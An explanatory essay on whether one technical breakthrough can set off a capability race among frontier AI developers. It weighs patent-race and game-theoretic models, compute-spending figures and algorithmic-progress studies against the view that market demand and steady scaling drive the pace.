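# Whether a Single Technical Innovation Can Start a Capability Race Among AI Developers

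## What a capability race is, and how to tell that an innovation started one

In a capability race, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) speed up because a rival has advanced or because they expect it to, and the rival speeds up in response. Most of these developers are frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose best models are among the most capable of their time. Several times since 2012, developers have spent more and moved faster after a new technical method appeared. It is hard to tell whether the method was the cause, because the number of customers, investment and computing power also grew greatly in the same years.

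There are roughly three views on whether a single innovation can start a capability race. Some people hold that it can, because a breakthrough shows every rival that something is possible and puts those who are late to match it at a disadvantage. Others hold that sales, investors and the steady growth of computing power explain the pace of development, and that no particular method made much difference to it. A third group holds that developers start racing because of what they believe a rival has or will soon have, whether or not the rival has made a real advance.

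### From compute to capability

A laboratory makes a more capable model out of compute, methods and staff. Compute means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Training a language model consists of adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output improves, and every adjustment costs arithmetic. The methods (how the network's parts fit together, what data it sees, what the training rewards) determine how much capability a given amount of arithmetic yields. Staff invent the methods and choose which ones to try. Compute is the largest bill. Epoch AI, in *Compute accounts for the majority of expenses of AI companies* (2026), estimated that it made up 54 to 62 percent of costs at three developers, against less than 25 percent for staff. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the industry.)

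*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a single laboratory, divides the uses of compute into serving customers, capability research and safety research, which all draw on the same chips. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, according to its 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. At most 27 percent of that spending went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

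Only a small part of AI developers' research compute spending goes to the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax (the latter two are smaller Chinese developers). The rest goes to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Most of the money therefore goes toward finding out what works, and a competitor who learns this from the leader could in principle avoid much of that expense.

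Gan writes the speed at which capability improves as

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the laboratory's total compute and x the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) stands for how productive research is when the best model has capability F, and ε for how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan assumes ε = 1/2, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was, not to half. A new method has no symbol of its own in this equation. The natural way to add one is as a jump in φ: from that day on, the same chips buy faster progress.

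### What can change in weeks, and what takes years

A laboratory can change how it divides its compute between uses within weeks. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted by Tom's Hardware, so managers can move chips from one job to another. But cloud companies run some of the models on their own hardware, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack the operational control to move that hardware to research. Gan points out that Anthropic also warns investors that leased infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change.

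Adding to the total is slower. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough delays by size of investment. Renting less than $30 million worth of chips involves almost no wait, and buying up to about $1 billion worth takes around half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Some projects are faster, and Elon Musk's company xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI follows by satellite take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

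A laboratory that needs compute quickly can also rent an existing data centre. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), describes agreements of May 2026 under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and its successor. The capacity ramps up in May and June, so Anthropic gains access within weeks to an amount of compute that would take years to build.

Even so, developers are likely to respond to an innovation first by privately reassigning chips and people. They put up new buildings much later, if at all.

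### Mutual reaction and market pressure

Suppose two laboratories each triple their spending in a year because their own customers are queuing. Neither would have slowed down if the other had stood still, so they were not in a race. Market pressure is the spending and speed that customer demand, investors and ordinary product competition would produce without the innovation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes Anthropic moving to secure more compute in response to rapidly growing demand for its models, which is a clear example of market pressure. The boundary between market pressure and a race is not sharp, because firms in any competitive market watch each other. But in a race, one developer's advance makes a second developer speed up, which in turn makes the first speed up again.

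*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the difference as a formal game. Developers work over a number of rounds towards a large prize. A developer that skips safety procedures moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others follow them in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Only the copiers react to an opponent within a race. Two developers that always skip safety procedures move equally fast, but neither would change its behaviour if the other did.

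Han and colleagues found that when the prize is close, removing the players who copy others does not change the overall outcome of their game, because developers in the model also drift over time towards whichever strategy is most successful. The game covers safety shortcuts rather than speed in general, but the result is a warning that a field full of hurried developers is not by itself evidence that they are responding to one another.

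### Innovations, launches and bigger models

An innovation here means a new technical method or architecture (the arrangement of a neural network's parts). One example is reasoning training, in which developers reward a language model for correct final answers and it learns to work through long problems. A product launch puts a model in front of customers and need not involve any new method. The standard example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The chipmaker Nvidia's AI-related sales then rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A bigger model applies known methods with more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of its GPT language models, until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

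Any of these can make a rival hurry, and real releases tend to combine them. When a developer introduces a new method in a larger model as part of a new product, it may be unclear which of these the rival is responding to.

Calling the innovation a trigger implies that without it the speed-up would not have happened, or would have come much later. This claim depends on what developers would have done if the method had not appeared, which nobody can observe. The length of the delay matters because few methods have only one possible inventor. If a second laboratory would have found the same method three months later, the innovation brought the speed-up forward by perhaps three months, and "trigger" is too strong a word.

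It is safer to ask whether the speed-up would have come anyway, and when, than to ask what share of it the innovation explains, because such shares can be unstable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that hurry both because they want a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the baseline, removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing laboratories and laboratories under a common speed rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for only 65 percent, so its share must be well under half when it is removed second. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives, in effect, triple weight to every private gain from speed. The numbers come from an illustrative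 scenario with assumed inputs, but the logic plausibly applies to a new method that arrives in a market where demand is already booming.

### Four tests

The evidence has to be indirect because nobody can rerun history without the innovation. Four tests help: timing, direction, excess and reaction. The first two help show whether the method mattered to developers at all, and the last two help show whether rivalry rather than sales caused the effect.

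One test is whether developers changed their behaviour only after the innovation. If a laboratory had already doubled its research team in the spring, a rival's paper in the autumn cannot be the reason. But both the innovation and the response are hard to date. Developers spend research compute on a model months before its release, which is why Denain and Wu match each period's spending to models that came out a quarter later. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a data centre that opens a month after a breakthrough is the result of a much earlier decision.

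The innovation also has two dates, the day it worked inside the laboratory and the day outsiders learned of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI competition, includes this delay in its model by letting rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. Parallel work can also be mistaken for a response, because a laboratory that was already pursuing the same idea may release its version soon after a rival does, even though the release would have come anyway.

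Direction concerns where the resources went. A general rise in spending could have many causes, but if chips and staff moved into the new method at the expense of other work, the method probably contributed to the rise. Outsiders rarely see such shifts. Anthropic, for example, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Outsiders can estimate the cost of final training, but at OpenAI in 2024 that was about $500 million out of $5 billion of research compute, so a large shift among the experiments could go unnoticed. The test can also give a false positive, because a laboratory may move resources into a method that is cheaper or sells better without speeding up its work.

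The excess test is whether the change was larger than the earlier trend and demand would predict. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides an example. In February 2026, the institute projected that the largest cloud companies would have combined capital expenditures of $155.1 billion in the first quarter. By its measure, they spent $156.1 billion. The excess was 0.6 percent, so whatever happened in AI that winter had no visible effect on the total.

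Each laboratory needs its own baseline. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at three times a year (Anthropic's at four), and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's revenue growth at about 3.4 times a year. A tripling is therefore roughly what trend and demand would predict, and need not reflect panic. At Anthropic, demand grew much faster than spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that second-quarter revenue rose 1,368 percent from the year before, while compute costs rose 300 percent.

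These baselines can conceal a race. If developers have been racing for years, the trend already includes the racing, and a projection from it will show nothing unusual. A better method also wins customers, so the innovation may have created the demand that seems to explain the spending. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, and a company short of compute may be unable to exceed the baseline even if it wants to speed up.

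The last test is reaction, meaning whether memos, statements or decisions give the rival's result as the reason. This is the only direct test of the link between one developer and another, but it is also the one that depends most on what people want others to hear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, that is, AI systems that help to build better AI systems. On its face, that is a written motive for racing. But companies write prospectuses for investors, who want to know what their money is for. The claim, as Mowshowitz describes it, also concerns what rivals may do in future rather than any particular result of theirs, which fits the view about beliefs better than the view about breakthroughs.

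Executives can cite a rival to justify a plan they had already made. If they don't mention a rival, that does little to show the rival had no influence, since most of the relevant memos are never made public. The most convincing evidence is a decision that required a sacrifice, such as dropping a project or bringing forward a release within days of the rival's announcement, with the reason written down before anyone had a motive to make it sound better.

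## The case that a breakthrough can start a race

A laboratory that drops one of its own projects to chase a rival's result must have changed its view of something important because of that result. The case that a breakthrough can start a race rests on four such changes. The result shows that a method works, which makes following it less risky. It raises the gains from winning or the harm from losing. It can make the leader's old advantages worthless, putting laboratories that were far behind level with it. And if rivals already have enough compute to use the method, they can respond at once.

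Most of the relevant theory comes from the economics of patent races, in which firms compete to make the same discovery first. A patent race has a finish line and usually a single winner, but AI development may have neither, so applying the results to AI requires some care.

### News that the method works

Suppose a laboratory thinks a new training method has a one-in-five chance of working. It will probably assign the method a few people and some spare chips. Once a rival shows that the method works, the laboratory has a much stronger reason to pursue it, even if the rival publishes nothing about how it did it.

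Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modeled this idea with two competing firms that do not know the hazard rate, which is a firm's chance of making the discovery in the next short stretch of time. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other falls further behind and becomes less likely to win. But the trailing firm also learns that the project may be easier than it had feared ("If you can do that, why not me?"), so it expects to need less time. Earlier models included only the first effect. In Choi's model, the trailing firm's response depends on which effect is larger.

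Firms also learn from failure. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, firms that go a long time without success become pessimistic about whether the innovation is possible, so they cut their research and may drop out. Together, the two models suggest why the response to a breakthrough could be sudden. A field may have neglected an idea for years only because nobody had made it work, and one success changes everyone's estimate of its chances at once.

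Choi also suggests that the model may explain why firms shelve innovations. A firm that expects its success to encourage its competitors has a reason to keep that success secret, and a breakthrough that nobody hears about cannot start a race this way.

This argument is incomplete, because good news about a method would also speed up a laboratory with no rivals. A speed-up becomes a race only if each laboratory's effort depends on the other's.

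### What losing costs

A breakthrough can raise the stakes by increasing the prize for success or the loss from being beaten. A bigger prize gives any laboratory a reason to work harder, even without competitors, while a bigger loss matters only to a laboratory that thinks somebody may beat it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that includes how much developers mind losing. In the model, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. A number between 0 and 1, called enmity, measures how bad a developer considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster that destroys everything of value in the race. If all developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is the capability gap between the top two developers divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of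 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5. If enmity doubles to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25.

In the model, developers give up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, so a breakthrough that made losing look worse would make the leader go faster. Bova et al. are interested in the reverse. If developers commit to giving away part of the winner's profits, coming second is less bad, and they can be more careful.

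### A worked example

A small model, the author's own and with invented numbers, shows how feasibility and the cost of losing work together. A method is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, two laboratories succeed independently with probabilities x and y, which also measure their efforts. A sole winner gets V, and joint winners get V/2 each. A laboratory that fails while the other succeeds loses L. Effort costs the first laboratory x²/2, so each further bit of effort is more expensive than the last. Its expected payoff is

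p[x(1 − y)V + xyV/2 − (1 − x)yL] − x²/2

and the effort that makes this as large as possible is

x = p[V + y(L − V/2)]

How one laboratory's effort affects the other's depends on whether L is greater than V/2. A rival's success halves what a successful laboratory earns, which discourages effort, but it also imposes a loss on a laboratory that fails, which encourages effort. If L is greater than V/2, the second effect is stronger, and more effort by one laboratory makes more effort worthwhile for the other. Economists call such efforts strategic complements. If L is smaller than V/2, a laboratory tries less when its rival works harder.

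V is 0.5 in the table. The last column gives the equilibrium, the level at which each laboratory's choice is its best response to the other's.

| Chance the method works | Loss if beaten | Effort without a rival | Effort with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Rivalry adds only 0.01 to effort while people think the method will probably fail, but 0.27 after the good news. The loss from being beaten is the same in both cases, but before the news a laboratory has little reason to worry that a rival will succeed.

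The extra effort builds up as each laboratory responds to the other, which distinguishes a race from two firms that are merely busy at the same time. At p = 0.8, each laboratory's best reply is 0.40 plus 0.4 times the other's effort. If its rival's effort is 0.40, the laboratory raises its own to 0.56. The best reply to 0.56 is 0.62, and effort continues to rise in smaller steps towards 0.67.

Still, when a rival is present, the news raises effort by 0.56, and 0.30 of that would have happened without the rival. An observer who attributed the whole sixfold rise to racing would be wrong about more than half of it.

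Both laboratories would be better off if neither responded to the other. With both at an effort of 0.67, each expects to lose 0.18. If both held their effort at 0.40, each would expect to lose only 0.10. But a laboratory that quit while its rival stayed at 0.67 would expect to lose 0.40, because its rival could still beat it.

This argument depends on L, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. A laboratory with many paying customers could lose a lot if a rival's model were clearly better, while a new company with no customers has less to lose. If L is zero, rivalry lowers effort from 0.40 to 0.33, and the same news causes a speed-up but no race.

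*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) offers some support for complementarity. In its model, two firms must complete two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. While both remain active, each firm's optimal effort rises with the other's at every stage. The faster a rival works, the less it is worth to still be in the race, so the more a firm gains by succeeding now. But the model allows only one winner, and the result may be weaker where several developers can sell similar products, as they do in AI.

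### When old leads lose their value

Firms in race models generally try hardest when they are close together. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro found that both firms speed up if the follower draws level, because the former leader now has more to lose, the former follower has more to win, and each reacts to the other's extra effort.

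The pattern also appears with real people. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which randomly and anonymously paired players invested in a simulated patent race. Average effort was highest among tied players.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model a race with a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step cheaply, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It knows how far its rival had got by the end of the last period but not what the rival is doing now. A firm with no competitor always takes single steps. If two firms are level and not too many steps remain, both take double steps. If one firm is a single step behind, it sometimes takes double steps and sometimes quits, and the leader has to vary its pace because it cannot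 tell which the follower will do. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader goes back to single steps.

In this model, a larger prize makes level firms sprint over a longer stretch of the race, but it has no effect once one firm is two steps ahead. A breakthrough that only made AI more valuable would therefore not bring a firm that far behind back into the race, but one that closed the gap could.

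A new method closes the gap between developers if it makes the leader's earlier progress irrelevant. One laboratory may be ahead because it has spent years refining a particular way of training models. If a different method replaces it, that experience may be worth little, and every laboratory starts again from roughly the same place. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, is often said to have made older fleets count for little in a similar way.

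One weakness in this argument is that the laboratory that invents the new method starts with a lead in it. The breakthrough puts its rivals level with one another, but it puts them level with the inventor only if that lead is small or they can copy the method quickly. Chips, customers and good engineers also remain useful under almost any method, so a laboratory that led because it had more of them will probably stay ahead.

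### Compute that is already there

Laboratories can reassign chips much faster than they can add them, so a rival that already has enough chips can respond to a new method almost immediately. An overhang is existing compute that a new method could immediately put to much better use. The researcher Andy Jones raised the possibility of an overhang after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

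Large laboratories may well have a compute overhang, since they use much of their research compute for experiments, which managers can change. But the chips in an overhang are usually already in use, so moving them means stopping other work. A response that looks easy from outside may have required the laboratory to give up a project it cared about.

An overhang could also help the follower more than the inventor. If two laboratories both know the new method, Gan's equation implies that the one with four times as much research compute improves twice as fast. A small laboratory that makes a breakthrough may therefore find one with more compute gaining on it within months. The small laboratory then has reason to hurry as well, so each developer is responding to the other.

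Patent-race models include little about idle or redirected equipment. The nearest result concerns delayed information in the step model. Because the leader learns what the follower did only after the period has ended, a follower that is one step behind can take two steps while the leader takes one, and draw level before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues show that as the delay shrinks towards zero, even a tiny gap makes the follower drop out. Chips that are already in place would similarly help a follower close the gap before the leader has time to react, although this is an analogy and the theorem does not cover it.

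### When the laggard gives up

The same body of theory also contains a serious objection. A breakthrough puts its inventor ahead, and in several of these models a lead ends the race.

The most extreme example is the simplest model in the paper by Fudenberg and his co-authors. Each of two firms becomes more likely to make a discovery the longer it has worked on it. The prize is too small for both to cover their costs if they keep going until one succeeds. Neither can work faster than the other, so the firm that started first always has more experience. The second firm therefore drops out immediately, however short the head start, even though it could have made the discovery first by luck.

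The reasoning works backwards from a later date. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even against an active competitor. After that it will never leave, so the follower would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves at the start to save money. This is called ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

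In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and a rival can affect its behaviour only in the first stage. Vickers (1985), in his thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that being "far enough ahead" in this model depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it does research. A wealthy laboratory that is months behind on a new method may therefore not be behind in the model's terms.

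In both of these results, a follower has little chance of gaining the lead, because the first doesn't let anyone overtake in experience and the second doesn't involve luck. A follower has more reason to stay in the race when firms can overtake by luck. Fudenberg and his co-authors show this with a two-stage race in which the firm with less experience may still complete the first stage first and take the lead. Vickers also studied a contest like a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both players slow down markedly once one has a lead, but neither stops until somebody has won.

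Grossman and Shapiro's simulations fit the breakthrough view less well. When one firm completed the first stage, the closest thing in their model to a breakthrough, it typically sped up and the follower slowed down. They varied the prize from 20 to 500 and fixed costs from 10 to 200, along with the interest rate and the cost of working faster, and found no case in which the follower increased its effort, though they showed that such a case is possible in principle. The follower was most likely to quit if fixed costs were high or the prize was small.

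However, the firms in that model know from the start how difficult each stage is, so they learn nothing from a rival's success about whether the work can be done. The simulations therefore measure only the discouraging one of the two effects Choi describes. This makes them a poor guide to a surprise breakthrough, though a good one to a breakthrough that everyone expected.

*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives another reason to doubt that followers always slow down. In many race models, a firm's past learning does not affect its current chance of success. Doraszelski includes this effect and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

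### What second place is worth

The worked example also shows when the surprise that a method works outweighs a rival's lead. Suppose the rival has already succeeded, and everyone now knows the method works. The laggard can still match it, and its best effort now equals the value of a late success, including any loss it avoids. Before the news, with p at 0.2, its effort was 0.11. It therefore speeds up if a late success is worth more than 0.11, which is less than a quarter of the value of winning alone. If everyone had already thought the method 80 percent likely to work, that threshold would have been 0.67. If a late success is worth nothing, the laggard quits in either case.

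A breakthrough is most likely to speed up rivals when few people expected it and latecomers can still benefit from it, and most likely to end the race when everyone saw it coming and the first laboratory gets all the benefit.

Whether a firm that is behind keeps racing also depends on the cost of continuing. Development has no direct cost in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg wrote with Andrew Koh more than forty years after the patent-race paper. In both of the main patterns of behaviour they study, a firm that is strictly behind races to catch up. It would save nothing by stopping, so the old argument for dropping out does not apply. AI laboratories do pay heavily for compute, but they have already bought or contracted for some of it, and dropping out would not recover all of that spending.

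*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) applies these ideas to two states developing AI. In each period a state can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit, and at some unknown point one will also produce "transformative" AI, which gives a large reward to the state that reaches it first and harms the other. A state that is behind drops out once the gap is large enough if the immediate benefits are small, but if they are large it keeps investing however far behind it is, even when its chance of reaching transformative AI first is close to zero.

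The two states can also avoid a race if the leader agrees to share some of its older discoveries and the laggard stops doing research in return. When the immediate benefits of discoveries are small enough, a larger gap makes a race easier to avoid, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. In other cases, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. For one set of numbers, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. A single unexpected discovery by either side could therefore end the deal and start a race.

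Fear of the rival can also keep a laggard in the contest in a more dangerous way. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. A laggard with very little chance of winning does not gamble on safety, but one that is closer and fears the other side's victory is willing to cut corners, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. A breakthrough that leaves a fearful rival slightly behind could therefore lead to hastier deployment than one that brings the two level, although in the models of research effort, rivals try hardest when they are tied.

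Today's AI laboratories look more like the case with large immediate benefits, since they earn billions from models that are nowhere near a final prize. One breakthrough is therefore unlikely to drive out a well-funded competitor, but it is also less clear that the breakthrough caused the competitor's effort. Stafford and Trager call the contest between their two states a "Perpetual Race", but a laggard with almost no hope of coming first invests because each advance pays for itself, and it would do much the same if the leader had discovered nothing.

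## The case that the race comes from markets and steady scaling

People who hold the market view think that, for most of the industry most of the time, each advance pays for itself, so laboratories have reason to hurry even without a rival's breakthrough. The commercial prize existed before any particular method, and developers would compete for it even if no new method appeared. They progress by adding compute and making many small improvements. Breakthroughs happen because competing laboratories pay for the research behind them, so on this view a breakthrough is a result of the race rather than its cause.

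Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, laboratories could be hurrying for commercial gain even if a few discoveries accounted for most of their technical progress.

### A race with no breakthrough in it

Gan's model of rival laboratories shows how strongly a prize can drive competition without any new method. Three equal laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, whatever the laboratories do. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, because more capable models help more with research.

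Each laboratory decides only what share of its compute to put into capability research for the whole period. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. If capability research gets 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25 percent extends the period only to 22.1 months, because compute keeps growing in the meantime.

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three hoped to gain. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about how to control its models when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some danger. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also repeats the main calculations with 25 percent.

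If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a prize worth three times what every laboratory gets regardless. A laboratory that finishes after T months has a chance of winning proportional to e^(−κT), where κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Against two otherwise equal rivals, that lead raises its chance of winning from a third to 55 percent, which helps but does not guarantee the prize.

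### Why the laboratories don't wait

Gan measures how much safer one more month would have to make the industry before a laboratory accepted the delay. The measure is the cut in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks.

Under a common rule, one research share binds all three laboratories. If they all slow down equally, each still has a one-third chance of the prize, so the only cost of delay is that the gains come later. A cut of 0.25 percent is enough to justify a month. A laboratory that decides alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it needs a cut three times as large, 0.75 percent. If speed also improves its chance of the prize, the required cut is

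Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which Gan sets at one half. With three laboratories, this comes to 8.3 percent, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

The table shows the consequences for speed and danger. The 37-month figure in the second row comes from applying Gan's formula for finishing dates to that row's research share.

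| What a laboratory takes into account | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize contest and a third of the danger it adds | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize contest and all of the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

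The 69-point gap between a race and a common rule has two causes: the contest between laboratories, and their failure to count all the danger they add. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing it after the laboratories already count all the danger closes 39 percent, so the average is 65 percent. When the danger at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. The contest is therefore the larger cause only if AI development is very dangerous.

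One laboratory holding back alone reduces the risk much less than a rule all three follow. If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, because it does not change how much each company gains from speed.

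### What the assumptions decide

The 18 months and the 50 percent research share are scenario inputs, while the 69 months is a result. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would pick exactly that share. This attributes to the contest whatever impatience and shared danger leave unexplained, so the contest's large role comes partly from how κ was chosen. With half the value of κ, the laboratories put 8 percent of their compute into research and take 29.4 months; with double the value, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take 14.6 months. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads to a 50 percent share.

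The model also leaves out much of what people usually mean by a market, because revenue from customers during the takeoff period does not affect what the laboratories try to maximise. This helps explain why research falls to almost nothing without the contest. A real company with no rivals would still want better models to sell, and probably would not cut its research compute to a third of one percent.

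In the baseline, a small change in one laboratory's speed gives the others no reason to change theirs. The laboratories all want the same prize but barely react to one another, so their behavior looks more like a response to market pressure than a capability race as defined at the start. The number of competitors matters more. Two laboratories would each put 11 percent of their compute into research and take 27.7 months, while four would each put in 95 percent and take 14.6 months. In this model, a well-funded newcomer can speed up the whole industry without inventing anything.

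Gan's model contains no breakthrough, but one is easy to add. Suppose a new method doubles the productivity of research from the first day. If all three laboratories have it and keep their research shares at 50 percent, the takeoff period falls from 18 to 11.2 months without any extra effort. If one laboratory keeps the method to itself throughout, it finishes 6.8 months before the others and its chance of the prize rises from 33 to 45 percent. The other two laboratories' gain from saving a month falls by less than 2 percent, so their behavior changes little.

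The market view would predict this result, but the result depends on what the model leaves out. Unlike in Choi's model, the two laboratories learn nothing about what is possible from a rival's success, and the loser only misses the prize, as in the case L = 0 of the worked example. The exercise shows that a breakthrough need not start a race among companies that already have a prize to compete for, but it doesn't show how real companies would react to one.

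The prize contest also depends on secrecy. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that laboratories in practice publish late and leave things out, so part of the contest would remain.

### Drug companies and disk drives

Other industries offer some evidence on whether firms react to their rivals' research. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal records from ten large drug companies. The records broke down spending by research programme, so the study could compare what competitors spent on the same kind of drug. If the companies were racing, each company's spending on a programme should have moved with its rivals' spending on the same kind of drug.

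A scientific discovery can make a whole field more promising and lead every company to spend more at once, even if none is responding to its rivals. After Cockburn and Henderson accounted for such shared changes in opportunity, rivals' investments were only weakly related. Companies also tended to do better in their own research when their rivals did well, which suggests that they learned from one another. In a winner-takes-all race, a rival's success should have left less for them to find.

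This is evidence against racing, but not against the importance of breakthroughs. Someone who looked only at when and where companies spent money could easily mistake a shared response to a discovery for a race. Drug discovery is also slower than AI development, and because patents protect particular compounds, several companies can often sell different drugs for the same condition.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988 and measured innovation by improvements in how densely their drives stored data. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did. This is the opposite of Harris and Vickers's theoretical result that the leader tries harder, and it does not fit models in which a firm that is behind gives up.

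Lerner's disk-drive result makes it less likely that a breakthrough forces followers out of the market, but it does not show that the leader's advances caused the followers' effort. Trailing firms seem to have been trying to catch up, which is consistent with a race. However, catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can learn from products already on sale. A trailing firm might also have improved its drives because customers would not buy outdated ones.

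### Many small gains or a few large ones

Long-run averages give some support to the claim that progress is steady. Researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute is needed to reach a given performance because methods have improved. One estimate put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this gain came from hundreds of minor improvements, no single one could have affected the pace much.

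Gundlach and co-authors (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of the gain by removing important innovations from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that the untested ones would contribute less than another factor of 10. Combined, these innovations explain less than a factor of 100, far short of the 22,000-fold gain.

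Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and co-authors trained models of different sizes using the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, while the gains from many other innovations changed little with scale. The researchers extrapolated to larger models and added estimates from the literature, which let them account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

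This is a problem for the market view, because a smooth average can hide a few large changes. But it doesn't fully support the breakthrough view either. Suppose a method's advantage doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. If the method halves the compute needed at a small scale, it cuts it by a factor of 64 once compute has grown 100,000-fold. Most of the benefit of a single invention then arrives over years, as developers add chips. Progress in those years would look like the result of steady scaling, but it would require both the new method and the extra compute.

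A method like this may also provoke little reaction at first, because it looks like a modest improvement in small experiments. If rivals do respond, the largest laboratories should respond most, because developers with more compute have more to gain from it.

The large gains in these figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and a factor of about three remains unexplained. The figures also stop in 2023, before reasoning training became common. They measure how efficiently developers could train models, not whether a laboratory hurried because of a rival.

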